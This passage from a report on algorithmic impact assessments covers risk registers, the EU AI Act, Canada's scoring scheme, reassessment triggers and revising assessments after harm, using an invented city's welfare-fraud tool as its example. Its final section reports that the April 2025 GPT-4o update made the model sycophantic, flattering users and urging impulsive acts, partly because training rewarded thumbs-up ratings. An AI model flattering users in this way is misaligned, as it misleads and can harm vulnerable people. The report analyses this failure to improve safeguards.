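A thorough assessment may also change nothing. Selbst describes how the US Supreme Court came to treat the National Environmental Policy Act as procedural, so an agency that has properly studied the damage can go ahead anyway. He recommends that laws on algorithms also require certain minimum outcomes. He also thinks regulators can learn from the assessment documents even when companies comply imperfectly.

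Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that accountability needs a body that can examine an assessment and demand changes. A company that commissions its own assessment and decides how to respond is judging itself. Their main example is a 2018 human rights assessment that Facebook commissioned on its role in Myanmar, where violence had forced about 650,000 Rohingya to flee to Bangladesh. The report listed effects on rights such as security and privacy. According to Metcalf and colleagues, it did not mention the refugee crisis, and it mentioned genocide only twice, both times in connection with steps Facebook had taken or could take to help.

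This is evidence that self-assessments can omit the worst harm, but one case can't show how often they do. Selbst relies mostly on analogy. Some assessments are also poor simply because the people doing them don't know how to assess the risks. FRA (2025), the EU's agency for fundamental rights, found that impact assessments did not systematically consider risks to rights, and its interviews showed that many people working with high-risk AI do not know how to assess such risks. Training helps with this lack of knowledge, while an outside reviewer helps when the problem is self-interest.

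Some evidence supports publishing assessments. In the Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and colleagues showed that commercial face-analysis software was least accurate for women with darker skin, and named the companies. Metcalf and colleagues report that a follow-up found the products named in the first audit were significantly less biased than comparable products the audit had not covered. The comparison involved only a handful of companies and measured errors in products already on sale, so it doesn't show that publishing an assessment before release would have the same effect. Facebook's report on Myanmar was also public. The company removed accounts linked to the Myanmar military, including its commander-in-chief's, but Metcalf and colleagues note that it faced no firm consequences.

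Paid outside review has limits as a remedy. Selbst expects assessors who depend on companies for business to try to keep a reputation for being friendly to them. The AI Now Institute warns that the technology industry is already taking a leading role in AI auditing and that audits can distract from more structural responses.

Stanford University avoids part of this problem by linking review to research grants. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the first year of the university's Ethics and Society Review. Researchers who apply to an AI funding programme must describe the risks their project poses to society and what they will do about them. At least two academics from different fields read each proposal, and the programme releases no money until the review is complete. The panel can recommend against funding, but the programme makes the final decision.

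The early statements provide some direct evidence that researchers assessed their own projects leniently. They would name a risk and then argue it was unlikely, so the organisers began requiring a specific measure against each risk. Panellists also raised new ethical issues in 26 of the 35 smaller projects. The researchers had most often discussed whether their data represented everyone, while the panel most often raised harm to particular groups.

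The review covered 41 proposals in its first year. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the 35 smaller ones to respond to its concerns, and eventually supported every project. Researchers from 23 of the smaller projects answered a survey, and 58% of them said the review had influenced their project's design. Among those the panel had asked to respond to its concerns, 67% said so. All the researchers surveyed were willing to go through the review again, though 37% of those who had not been asked to respond to concerns would do so only if required.

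These answers probably overstate the effect. A third of the projects did not reply, some researchers had applied partly because of the review, and nobody measured their views beforehand. In interviews covering 15 projects, four researchers could name a concrete change they had made. One had changed the project's main research question and was considering making privacy its focus.

Some of the promised safeguards were also weak. One team was developing a noninvasive way to detect stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to monitor staff. The panel accepted the project after the researchers promised to explain its privacy protections in all their papers, but an employer could later buy the technology without reading those papers.

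Stanford HAI (2024), the university's AI institute, reports that the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds by November 2024. The most common risk was bias, found in 80% of the institute's projects, followed by deliberate misuse in 61%. When safeguards are not enough for the level of risk, the panel now tells the funder that the benefits do not outweigh the risk. These figures show that a university can run such a review for years, but they do not measure whether it reduced harm.

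The invented city could copy the most important feature of Stanford's process by refusing to pay the provider until an outside panel has examined the harm scenarios and the residual risk. Its panel would need members from the communities affected, which Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge Stanford's first panel lacked. A panel of professors might not know, for example, how quickly a landlord starts sending letters.

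## The written record and the changes that reopen it

An outside panel can examine the invented city's decision only if someone has written it down. The city will also need the record in a few years, when the officials who chose the safeguards have moved to other jobs and nobody remembers which figures they relied on.

### What a register entry contains

A risk register has one entry for each harm scenario. Each entry should include the scenario, its ratings, the safeguard and the owner, who has to check that the safeguard works. The owner should be a person in a named post, because people in a department can easily leave the checking to someone else. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* addresses this with a matrix showing what each stakeholder is responsible for at each stage of a system's life. The researchers tried their framework on a housing-assistance tool at a public agency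 and a document-tagging tool at a private firm, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but the researchers had applied the framework themselves.

The entry also needs to state the residual risk. *DPIA-FRIA Model Template*, a Catalan form that combines data protection and rights assessments, has users estimate the impact and probability of a data security risk before and after the controls. Readers can then see how much the organisation expects its controls to reduce the risk.

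The remaining fields are easy to forget. The entry should record the source of the scenario, so that a later team knows whom to ask about it. It should also give the reasons for each rating, including any dissent, so that readers can see whether people disagreed about facts or values. It should name the person who accepted the residual risk, list the assumptions behind the estimates, and state what evidence would show it to be wrong. It also needs a review date and a version number. The city should keep the old versions, because otherwise someone could change a forecast after seeing the result.

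The invented entry below covers rent arrears, after the city has decided to shorten checks from six weeks to about two.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and version | R-14, version 2, 11 January 2027. Version 1, which assumed six-week checks, stays on file |
| Scenario | An honest claimant works shifts, rents her home and has no savings. The tool places her among the 1,000 because her income changes every month. An official stops payment until she proves her earnings. Her rent falls due and she goes into arrears. Eviction has its own entry, R-15 |
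| Source | Ethical matrix; two applicants and a debt adviser at the workshop; STPA for the delay over payslips |
| Likelihood before safeguards | About 120 cases a year among 2,000 applicants with irregular earnings |
| Severity, with reasons and dissent | High. Debt adviser: high, because paying late damages a tenancy even if the money arrives in the end. Finance officer: medium, because the city repays everything. The city's published rule is to use the highest rating |
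| Safeguards | The records team alerts the official on the day it files the payslips, and the official decides within two working days. The finance director rejected paying during checks because the city would recover little of the money from fraudsters |
| Owner | Head of the benefits office, who reviews the length of every check each month |
| Residual risk | About 30 cases of arrears a year |
| Accepted by | Director of social services, who can change the payment rule. The acceptance ends on 1 July 2027 |
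| Assumptions | Claimants can get payslips within a week. The debt adviser disputes this and reports that some employers take three weeks. No other office sees the ranking |
| What would show the entry wrong | 13 or more cases of arrears in a quarter, or payment stopped for more than 14 days in over 10% of checks |
| Review date | 1 July 2027, or earlier if a reassessment trigger is met |

The weakest part of this entry is the assumption about payslips. If many employers take three weeks to provide them, checks will last longer than two weeks however quickly the official acts, and the estimate of 30 cases will be too low. A panel member can find this problem because the adviser's objection is on record, and the city can check with some employers before launch.

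At an hour each, 40 entries like this would take one person a full working week. The city could write full entries for severe harms and a line or two for the rest, provided that someone checks that no severe harm was given a short entry.

### ISO/IEC 42005

An assessment also needs a record of the system as a whole. ISO/IEC (2025) covers this in ISO/IEC 42005, a 39-page standard on assessing the impact of AI systems on people and society. Its chapter on documentation covers:

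- the system's purpose and capabilities, and its intended and unintended uses
- the data, including their quality, and the algorithms and models
- the places and languages in which people will use the system, and the constraints of that setting
- the people directly affected and other interested parties
- benefits and harms, system failures and reasonably foreseeable misuse
- measures to address the harms and benefits

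Another chapter covers the process, including who is responsible and who approves the result. One clause covers setting thresholds for sensitive uses, restricted uses and the scales an organisation uses to measure impact. The invented city might classify any system that can interrupt a household's income as a sensitive use, which only the director can approve. It might also restrict use of the fraud ranking to the benefits office, so that if the housing office later asked for the ranking, staff would already know they could not simply share it.

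The standard has separate clauses on timing and on monitoring and review. ISO/IEC recommends assessing a system from design through use after release, and updating the assessment as needed. Each organisation has to decide what "as needed" means for its own system. An annex provides an example template of about seven pages for teams that don't want to design their own form.

ISO/IEC 42005 is guidance, so an organisation can follow it in part or not at all unless a law or contract requires more. The standard also costs 181 Swiss francs, which would discourage a benefit applicant from checking whether the city had followed it.

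### The EU's fundamental rights impact assessment

The EU AI Act makes part of this record a legal duty. Article 27 applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use most of the high-risk systems on the Act's own list. It also applies to companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using the system, the deployer has to describe:

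1. the process in which it will use the system
2. how long and how often it will use it
3. the categories of people likely to be affected
4. the specific risks of harm to them
5. how people will oversee the system
6. what it will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

If the invented city were in the EU, it would probably have to do this, because the list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits. The register entry above would supply much of the fourth and sixth items. Article 27 does not explicitly require the city to record who accepted the residual risk, who disagreed or which assumptions the estimates depend on, so keeping those fields would be the city's choice.

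The deployer sends the results to the national authority that supervises the AI market. Public authorities must also put a summary of the findings in a largely public EU database. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment or on one by the provider. The invented provider's assessment would include little about local rents, so the city would need to add to it.

The deployer must update the assessment if it considers that any of the six items has changed or is out of date. Because this judgement is left to the deployer, a city that never looks at how long its checks last may sincerely believe that nothing has changed.

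The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* confirms that deployers must comply with the assessment requirement from 2 December 2027. The Commission published the draft template and an explanatory notice on 16 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 15 January 2027. Its AI Office developed the template's questions with input from FRA, the EU's fundamental rights agency, and invited deployers to volunteer by 4 December to try them on their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final template, and the Commission plans an online version.

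*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, lets deployers refer to or copy relevant parts of a data protection impact assessment. Deployers then don't have to write the same description twice, but they could also carry over the neglect of other rights that Mantelero found in data protection assessments. In the Catalan template, the data protection assessment takes up 40 of the 64 pages and the fundamental rights assessment five, although some opening pages serve both.

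The Act generally covers high-risk systems put on the market before the new rules start only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. According to the regulation's introduction, this exemption also covers later copies of the same model if the design stays the same. A city that began using the invented tool in 2027 might therefore not need the assessment until August 2030. The exemption could also discourage improvements, because a redesign that removed the income signal might count as a significant change and end the exemption early.

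### Monitoring and incident reports

Articles 72 and 73 of the AI Act cover the period after release and place most of the work on the provider. Under Article 72, the provider of a high-risk system must collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written monitoring plan. The Commission was originally to prescribe a template for the plan, but the 2026 amendments replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027.

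Article 73 requires the provider to report a serious incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Final deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
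| A death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents, including serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate the incident, and it must inform the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Providers normally report to the authority in the country where the incident happened. Since the amendments, reports about some systems go to the Commission's AI Office instead, mainly where one company makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, or where the system is part of a very large online platform.

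The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) opened a consultation on how to apply these rules. In the draft, the European Commission (2025) aims to match the OECD's incident reporting framework wherever possible, which should make it easier to compare cases across countries.

Articles 72 and 73 still apply from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, because the amendments did not postpone them. But the rules that classify a benefits tool as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products only from 2 August 2028, so the two articles will probably have little effect on such systems before those dates.

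Even after that, many harms in the invented city would not have to be reported. A household that falls behind on its rent has probably not suffered a "serious incident" in the legal sense, even if 120 households fall behind every year. The higher error rate for people with irregular earnings might qualify if it amounted to unlawful discrimination, but someone would have to notice the pattern first. The city therefore needs its own, lower thresholds for reopening the assessment.

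### Canada's published assessments

Canadian federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use an automated system to make or support decisions that affect people's rights, privileges or interests. The government publishes these assessments in full.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about consultation and safeguards. The risk answers can add up to 169 points: 55 for data, 52 for impact on people and the environment, and 62 for the project, system, algorithm and decision combined. If a department earns at least 80% of the 77 points available for consultation and safeguards, it deducts 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the impact level: Level I up to 25%, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75% and Level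 IV above that.

Under this scoring, a system with the maximum score for impact and no other points would reach only 31%, which counts as "moderate impact". That case is extreme, but it shows how adding up points can hide a severe harm, much as averaging does.

A single point for consultation and safeguards can also change a system's level. Suppose a system has 95 risk points, or 56%, which puts it in Level III. With 61 points for consultation and safeguards it stays there, but with 62 its score drops to 48% and it moves to Level II. At Level III, an older text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from before its June 2025 revision, required a human to make the final decision and the department's most senior official to approve the system. It required neither at Level II.

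The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since an unknown safeguard earns no credit, but incautious for questions about risk. A department that doesn't know how a system affects people with disabilities can get a lower risk score than one that has looked and found a problem.

Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design and again before launch, when they publish the final version. After that, they must review, approve and update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functions or scope change. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat suggests more frequent reviews for systems that affect many people, work in a fast-changing environment or are rated Level III or IV.

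Some of these rules came from experience. The Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation draft, listed periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges. The government's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* then ensured that publication comes before launch. The June 2025 revision brought further changes, including stronger accountability for senior officials and more detailed questions about systems and their impacts, according to the government's *Progress on AI in government*.

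There is little outside research on the scheme. The World Privacy Forum (2024) found that the scheme's requirements and scoring have changed over time, and reported that the government team in charge calls it a work in progress. Improving the questions is sensible, but it means readers can't safely compare scores from different years.

It can also be hard to tell whether a department has updated the substance of an assessment. The Government of Canada's Open Government Portal lists one for a system that sorts visitor visa applications, released in January 2022 and modified in January 2025. The portal also lists two for veterans' benefits, released 13 months apart but modified on consecutive days in November 2024. The department may have reviewed both systems that week, or someone may have corrected the keywords. A version number and a sentence on what changed would show which happened.

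### Writing a reassessment trigger

A reassessment trigger is a condition, fixed in advance, that reopens the assessment. Most guidance describes triggers only in general terms. *How often are ethical risk assessments required?*, another British defence training card, calls for a new assessment when "something significant changes". It gives useful examples, such as moving a system from a non-operational to an operational setting or adding the ability to learn. But a project manager who wants to avoid a delay can usually argue that a change is not significant.

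The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* similarly calls for a new and updated assessment after "significant modifications". The invented city could replace such phrases with specific events, so that it is clear when a new assessment is due.

| Type of change | Too vague | Trigger for the invented tool |
|---|---|---|
| New purpose or users | The use of the tool changes significantly | An office other than the benefits office asks for the ranking |
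| New data or model | The provider makes a major update | The provider adds a data source, retrains the model or replaces it |
| Breached threshold | Harm to applicants increases | 13 or more cases of arrears in a quarter |
| Incident | A serious problem occurs | Anyone reports that a household lost its home after a check |
| Lapse of time | The city reviews the tool regularly | The date is 1 July 2027 |

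Each trigger also needs someone to watch for it and a source of information. The city will learn about a new model only if the contract requires the provider to announce changes, for example 30 days in advance. It will hear about evictions only if landlords, courts or advice centres know whom to tell.

Choosing a numerical threshold means trading false alarms against missed problems. The city expects 30 cases of arrears a year, or 7.5 a quarter, but the number will vary by chance. The table shows how often each threshold would reopen the assessment, assuming that cases occur independently.

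| Cases in a quarter needed to reopen the assessment | Chance in a quarter if the true rate is 30 a year | Chance in a quarter if the true rate is 60 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 48% | 98% |
| 13 | 4% | 73% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 12% |

With a threshold of 8, the city would reopen the assessment in about half of all quarters even if everything went as planned, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously. With a threshold of 20, the city would probably miss a doubling of the harm for more than a year. A threshold of 13 is a reasonable compromise, because it would cause a false alarm about once in six years and the city would almost certainly detect a doubling within a year.

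That calculation assumes the city hears about every case. It has no record of who has paid the rent, so it would have to ask people after each check. If only half of those in arrears replied, a true rate of 60 cases a year would look like the expected 30, and the chance of reopening the assessment would fall from 73% a quarter to 4%. The city could lower the threshold to allow for this, but it would need to know how many people fail to reply.

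The entry's other condition, about checks that stop payment for more than 14 days, is more reliable because the city can calculate it from its own payment records. It also gives an earlier warning, since a check runs late before the tenant misses the rent. But it measures the delay rather than the harm, so the city should keep both conditions.

Some changes are too gradual for any single event to reveal them. A provider might make ten small updates that together alter which applicants the tool flags, or rents might rise until a two-week gap does as much damage as a longer one once did. The simplest way to catch such changes is to set a fixed review date.

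People can ignore a date, however. In the invented entry, the director's acceptance of the risk ends on 1 July 2027. If the city also decides that it may not stop anyone's payment without a current acceptance, the harmful practice will stop when people forget the review. Anyone who wants to keep the six-week or two-week rule then has a reason to make sure the review happens.

### Publication and candour

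A team that expects outsiders to read its register may write less in it. A lawyer may advise against recording that the city expects 30 families to fall into arrears, because one of those families could use the sentence in court. A manager may fear bad press. Fraudsters might also use a published entry to learn which signals the tool relies on. If publication leads staff to discuss the worst harms only in meetings, the city loses the record it needs for its own decisions.

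There is little direct evidence of how large this effect is. The gaps that Allmendinger and colleagues found in company filings are consistent with it, but the filings don't show what companies write in private. Facebook's published report on Myanmar omitted the refugee crisis, but it is unclear whether this was because the report would be published or because Facebook controlled the study.

People are not necessarily candid in private records either. Stanford's researchers played down the risks of their own projects, although they were writing for other academics rather than journalists. A demanding reader and a well-designed form may encourage candor at least as much as secrecy does.

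Publishing the record lets people affected by the system correct it, which internal review cannot do. A shift worker who reads that claimants can get payslips within a week may know that her employer takes three weeks. She can tell the city before it relies on the assumption.

The law also affects what people are willing to write down. If a court punishes an organisation only for harms it knew about, the organisation is safest recording no risks at all. Providers in the EU have less to gain from leaving a risk out, because the AI Act covers reasonably foreseeable risks as well as known ones. A dated entry with a sensible safeguard could even help an organisation show that it took care.

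NASA collects confidential safety reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers, and removes identifying details before publishing them so that people can report candidly. The invented city could similarly publish its scenarios, ratings, dissent, safeguards and accepted risks, but leave out the names of junior staff and the exact signals the tool uses. The outside panel would read the full register and state publicly how many entries the city had shortened or withheld, and why. The public version should still name the director, because the director accepted a risk that other people will bear.

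A government could also measure the effect of publication. Before its departments begin, it could tell a random half that it will publish their registers and the other half that only an auditor will read theirs. Independent reviewers could then compare how many severe harms each group recorded and how specific the entries were.

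## Revising the assessment after a new harm is found

Even a carefully prepared risk register will contain mistakes, and an organisation often discovers them only after its system has harmed someone. It then has to help the people affected and find the mistake in the assessment, because the same mistake may be causing other harms that nobody has reported yet.

### Diagnosing the miss

The team should start with the version of the register in use when the harm occurred. There are four possible diagnoses, each requiring a different correction.

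| Diagnosis | Example from the invented city | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| The team never listed the harm | Eligible people stop applying because they fear an investigation | Add the scenario and find out why the search missed it |
| The team rated the harm too low | Far more tenants fall into arrears than the city forecast, although checks are as short as it planned | Correct the rating, and any others based on the same assumption |
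| The safeguard failed | The alert about new payslips goes to an official who is on leave | Repair the safeguard and check every scenario that depends on it |
| The team rated the harm correctly and the city accepted it | The city forecast 30 cases of arrears in a year, and 28 occur | Help the households and ask whether the risk is still acceptable |

A rating that was too low and a failed safeguard both produce more cases than forecast, so the team has to check whether the safeguard worked to tell them apart. The invented city's safeguard against arrears is to finish each check in about two weeks. If the checks took five weeks, the safeguard failed, but if they took two and tenants still fell behind, the city underestimated the damage a two-week gap does.

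Managers may prefer the last diagnosis because it involves the least work. It is also hard to disprove from a single case, since any one case could be among the 30 forecast, so the team should compare the total number of cases with the forecast. Even if the forecast was correct, the director might reconsider whether the risk is acceptable after hearing what happened to the 28 households.

### ISO 14971 and the NIST framework

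ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, gives manufacturers a well-developed procedure for learning from harm after a product's release. Bills describes how it developed in *Closing The Loop On Risk Management With ISO 14971:2019*, drawing on more than 20 years in the group responsible for the standard. The first edition, in 2000, had a very short clause on the subject. National committees twice asked for more guidance when they voted on new editions. ISO issued three pages of guidance in 2013, but few people knew it existed. The 2019 edition has a page and a half of requirements, and a companion report adds four and a half pages of guidance.

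BSI's *Production, post-production and the new ISO 14971* divides the manufacturer's work into four steps:

1. Set up a system for collecting and reviewing information, and include it in the risk management plan.
2. Actively collect information from users, suppliers and public sources, including information about similar products that are not medical devices.
3. Review whether any of it affects safety.
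4. Take action if it does.

Bills emphasises the word "actively" because a manufacturer that only waits for complaints no longer meets the standard. During the review, the manufacturer looks for a hazard nobody had recognised, a risk that is no longer acceptable, an overall residual risk that the benefits no longer outweigh, and a change in the state of the art, such as a safer alternative. The Johner Institute also asks whether the manufacturer had estimated probability and severity correctly. These questions cover most of the diagnoses above, but none is specifically about safeguards, so a team that used only these questions could raise a rating without noticing that an alert had stopped working.

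The manufacturer must decide what to do about the device, including units already on the market, and evaluate what the discovery means for its earlier risk management. Senior managers can then use this evaluation to judge whether the risk management process is adequate.

In June 2026, ISO (2026) published guidance on applying the standard to medical devices that use machine learning. According to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), manufacturers now have to define when they will retrain a model or return to an earlier version, and how often they will check for drift, a gradual change in the data or the model's performance. The guidance doesn't develop thresholds for drift, and it excludes devices that use large language models or other generative AI.

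The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) divides its AI Risk Management Framework, which covers AI in general, into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST recommends that organisations manage risk continuously throughout a system's life. In *Manage*, part of the framework's online playbook, NIST also has them decide whether to proceed with developing or deploying the system. NIST is updating the framework. Drawing on three workshops and a literature review, NIST (2026) found broad agreement that monitoring AI after release is necessary, but described the available methods and terminology as "still nascent and scattered".

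### Containing the harm and writing the scenario

Suppose the invented city's register has a separate entry for rent arrears among applicants with steady earnings. The city expected 2 cases for every 1,000 applications the tool flagged, because it assumed that people with regular jobs could get a payslip within a week. Six months after launch, the tool has flagged 500 applications and an advice centre has reported nine cases.

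The city has to stop the harm before it fully understands the cause. It could pay the nine households immediately and restart payment for anyone else still waiting for a payslip. A copy of NIST's playbook on myctrl.tools advises organisations to set thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, and to investigate the root causes whenever they bypass or deactivate one. The city should save the rankings and case files before the provider changes anything, or nobody may be able to reconstruct what happened. It should also check whether the law requires a report.

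The team then writes a harm scenario based on what happened to the nine households. Rismani and colleagues describe an unsafe control action in five parts: who acts, what they do, how it is unsafe, in what circumstances, and which hazard follows. In this case, an official withholds payment for too long while an employer's payroll company prepares a payslip, so an eligible household has no money. This format also shows who could prevent the harm. The official cannot speed up the payroll company, but the city could accept a bank statement instead of a payslip.

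### Updating the rating

Nine cases among 500 flags is a rate of 18 per 1,000, nine times the forecast. The city could simply replace the old figure, but a rate based on six months may be partly chance. If the forecast had good evidence behind it, the city should combine the two:

new estimate = (expected cases + observed cases) ÷ (weight of the forecast + flags observed)

The weight is the number of observations the forecast counts as. Suppose the city gave the forecast a weight of 1,000, as if it had already followed 1,000 flagged applications and seen 2 cases. The new estimate is (2 + 9) ÷ (1,000 + 500), or about 7.3 per 1,000. Statisticians get the same result from a beta distribution, the usual Bayesian model for updating a proportion.

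The result depends heavily on the weight.

| Weight of the forecast | Calculation | New estimate per 1,000 flags |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | (0.2 + 9) ÷ 600 | 15.3 |
| 1,000 | (2 + 9) ÷ 1,500 | 7.3 |
| 10,000 | (20 + 9) ÷ 10,500 | 2.8 |

A manager who wanted to play down the problem could choose a weight of 10,000. The city should therefore record the weight when it makes the forecast. If the forecast is a guess from a meeting, its weight should be much less than 1,000.

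The figure of 7.3 is doubtful for another reason. If the true rate were 2 per 1,000 and the cases were independent, the chance of nine or more in 500 would be about one in a million. The forecast was probably based on a false assumption, so averaging it with the new cases pulls the estimate towards a wrong number. But the cases may instead be connected. If all nine tenants worked for one employer whose payroll system broke down once, the same rate may not recur. The team should find out whether the cases are connected before it relies on any of these estimates.

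Unreported cases also make the estimate too low. The city knows how many applications the tool flagged, but it only hears about arrears if somebody reports them, so missing cases lower the numerator but not the denominator. If only half of the tenants in arrears told anyone, there were 18 cases, and the estimate rises to 20 in 1,500, or 13.3 per 1,000. Recent checks also lower the estimate. If 100 of the 500 applicants haven't reached their next rent day, the city is counting them as unharmed too early.

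Reports can also overstate the change in arrears between two periods. More tenants might come forward after a newspaper story about the checks, and arrears would appear to rise even if they had not. To avoid both problems, the city could telephone a random sample of flagged applicants and ask whether they have paid their rent.

### Correcting the rest of the assessment

The team next looks for similar scenarios elsewhere. Incident lists change quickly, so a search done before launch will soon be out of date. Tang and colleagues added 1,688 of the 2,034 incidents in their collection in an update covering November 2024 to June 2026.

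News of a harm in one system can be a reason to reopen the assessment of a similar one. In 2023, journalists found bias against parents in Rotterdam's system. Amsterdam piloted a similar model for detecting welfare fraud that year but did not check it for this bias. A procedure like that of ISO 14971 would have required the city to collect the Rotterdam finding as information about a similar product and look for the same fault in its own model.

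In the invented city, the nine cases also cast doubt on existing entries. The forecast of 30 cases a year among applicants with irregular earnings depends on the same assumption about payslips, and the eviction forecast depends on the number of tenants in arrears. The team can find these entries quickly if the register lists the assumptions behind each one. BSI explains that manufacturers must likewise determine whether to reassess any risk they have already estimated.

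The director accepted the risk based on forecasts that turned out to be wrong, so the city needs a new decision. According to Bills, device makers have had to weigh the overall residual risk against the benefits since 2019, even when the risk seems acceptable. The director would similarly compare the new total of expected arrears with the amount of fraud the checks uncover. Until there is a decision, the city should keep paying people during checks, because otherwise delaying the decision would have the same effect as approving the risk.

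The city also has to correct how it assesses risks. Its debt adviser had disputed the payslip assumption before launch, and staff recorded the objection but never phoned an employer to check. A rule that somebody must test every disputed assumption before launch might have prevented this mistake, whereas more brainstorming would not have. Organisations may often neglect such corrections. In the study of company filings, only 1% of the AI incidents led to a revision specific to the incident, although companies may have changed more internally.

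Finally, the city has to tell the people affected. It should write to all 500 flagged applicants, because some may be in arrears without having told anyone, and explain how to claim any late fees. It should also publish the corrected entry and tell the adviser who raised the objection. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a faulty ChatGPT update, OpenAI admits that it did not announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. Users who don't know that a system has changed are less likely to recognise a new problem and report it.

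### A harm that nobody listed

Suppose an adviser reports that 14 eligible people decided not to apply in the past three months because they feared an investigation. The register does not include this scenario, so the city has no earlier forecast to update. It also has no record of these people.

The 14 people are only those who spoke to one adviser, so the city has to estimate the total another way. Applications have fallen from 20,000 to 19,000 in a year. They fell by 3% in similar cities without such a tool, which would be 600 here, so the other 400 are unexplained. Some of the 400 people may have found work, and others may have been planning to commit fraud, which the checks are meant to deter. The city would need to survey eligible households to find out how many honest people decided not to apply.

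Even a rough range can show that a harm missing from the register could be larger than the one that takes up most of it. If all 400 were eligible for a full year of benefits, they would lose 20,800 weeks of payments. If only 40 were eligible, they would lose 2,080 weeks, still slightly more than the 2,000 weeks of payments that 1,000 two-week checks interrupt.

The existing safeguard may not help, because a shorter check matters to someone who fears losing two weeks' money but not to someone who fears questions about a lodger. The city could publish the share of checks that find nothing wrong and let people ask an advice centre about the process anonymously. The city cannot write to people who never applied, so it would have to reach them through advice centres, schools and clinics.

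The team should also look for other ways people avoid the checks, such as withdrawing a claim when a check begins or not reporting a change in income. The team missed this harm because it began with people who apply. Adding a permanent row to the ethical matrix for "people who could apply but don't" and comparing the number of applications with the number of eligible households each year would partly correct this.

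### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has described in unusual detail how it revised its assessment after one harm. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

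OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users, and others covered high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Staff experienced in designing the model's behaviour talked to it, and a few users tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions.

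The fault came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One change rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the A/B test liked it, and later called this the wrong decision. Testing what users like is a poor way to detect flattery, since people often enjoy being flattered.

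Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times report based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, cites three who said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. On either account, OpenAI already knew of the hazard, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The company erred by not measuring the hazard and by trusting good test results over the people who had noticed it.

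OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. The restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic, though less so. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described "the last couple of" updates as too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go back further and lose improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

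OpenAI then revised its release checks. It said it would block a release over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It began adding tests for sycophancy, planned trials with volunteers before some releases, and promised to publish the known limitations of each update. It also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. Its description of how people use the product had missed this change, and a better test of the model alone would not have revealed it.

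OpenAI's May account mentioned emotional over-reliance as a concern, but a test for it did not become standard until October. In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI announced that it was adding emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for new models. It estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. That would be 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users that Hill and Valentino-DeVries report.

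OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives scores on the new tests, including scores for a version of GPT-5 that the company released in August, before the tests existed.

| Test | August version | October version |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27.3% | 92.6% |

The scores measure how often the model avoided breaking OpenAI's rules in its answers. The company chose cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August scores don't represent ordinary conversations. The October scores may be too high, because OpenAI used the same descriptions of good and bad answers to train the model and to track its performance. The comparison still shows that a model can pass the existing release checks while doing badly on a harm they don't cover.

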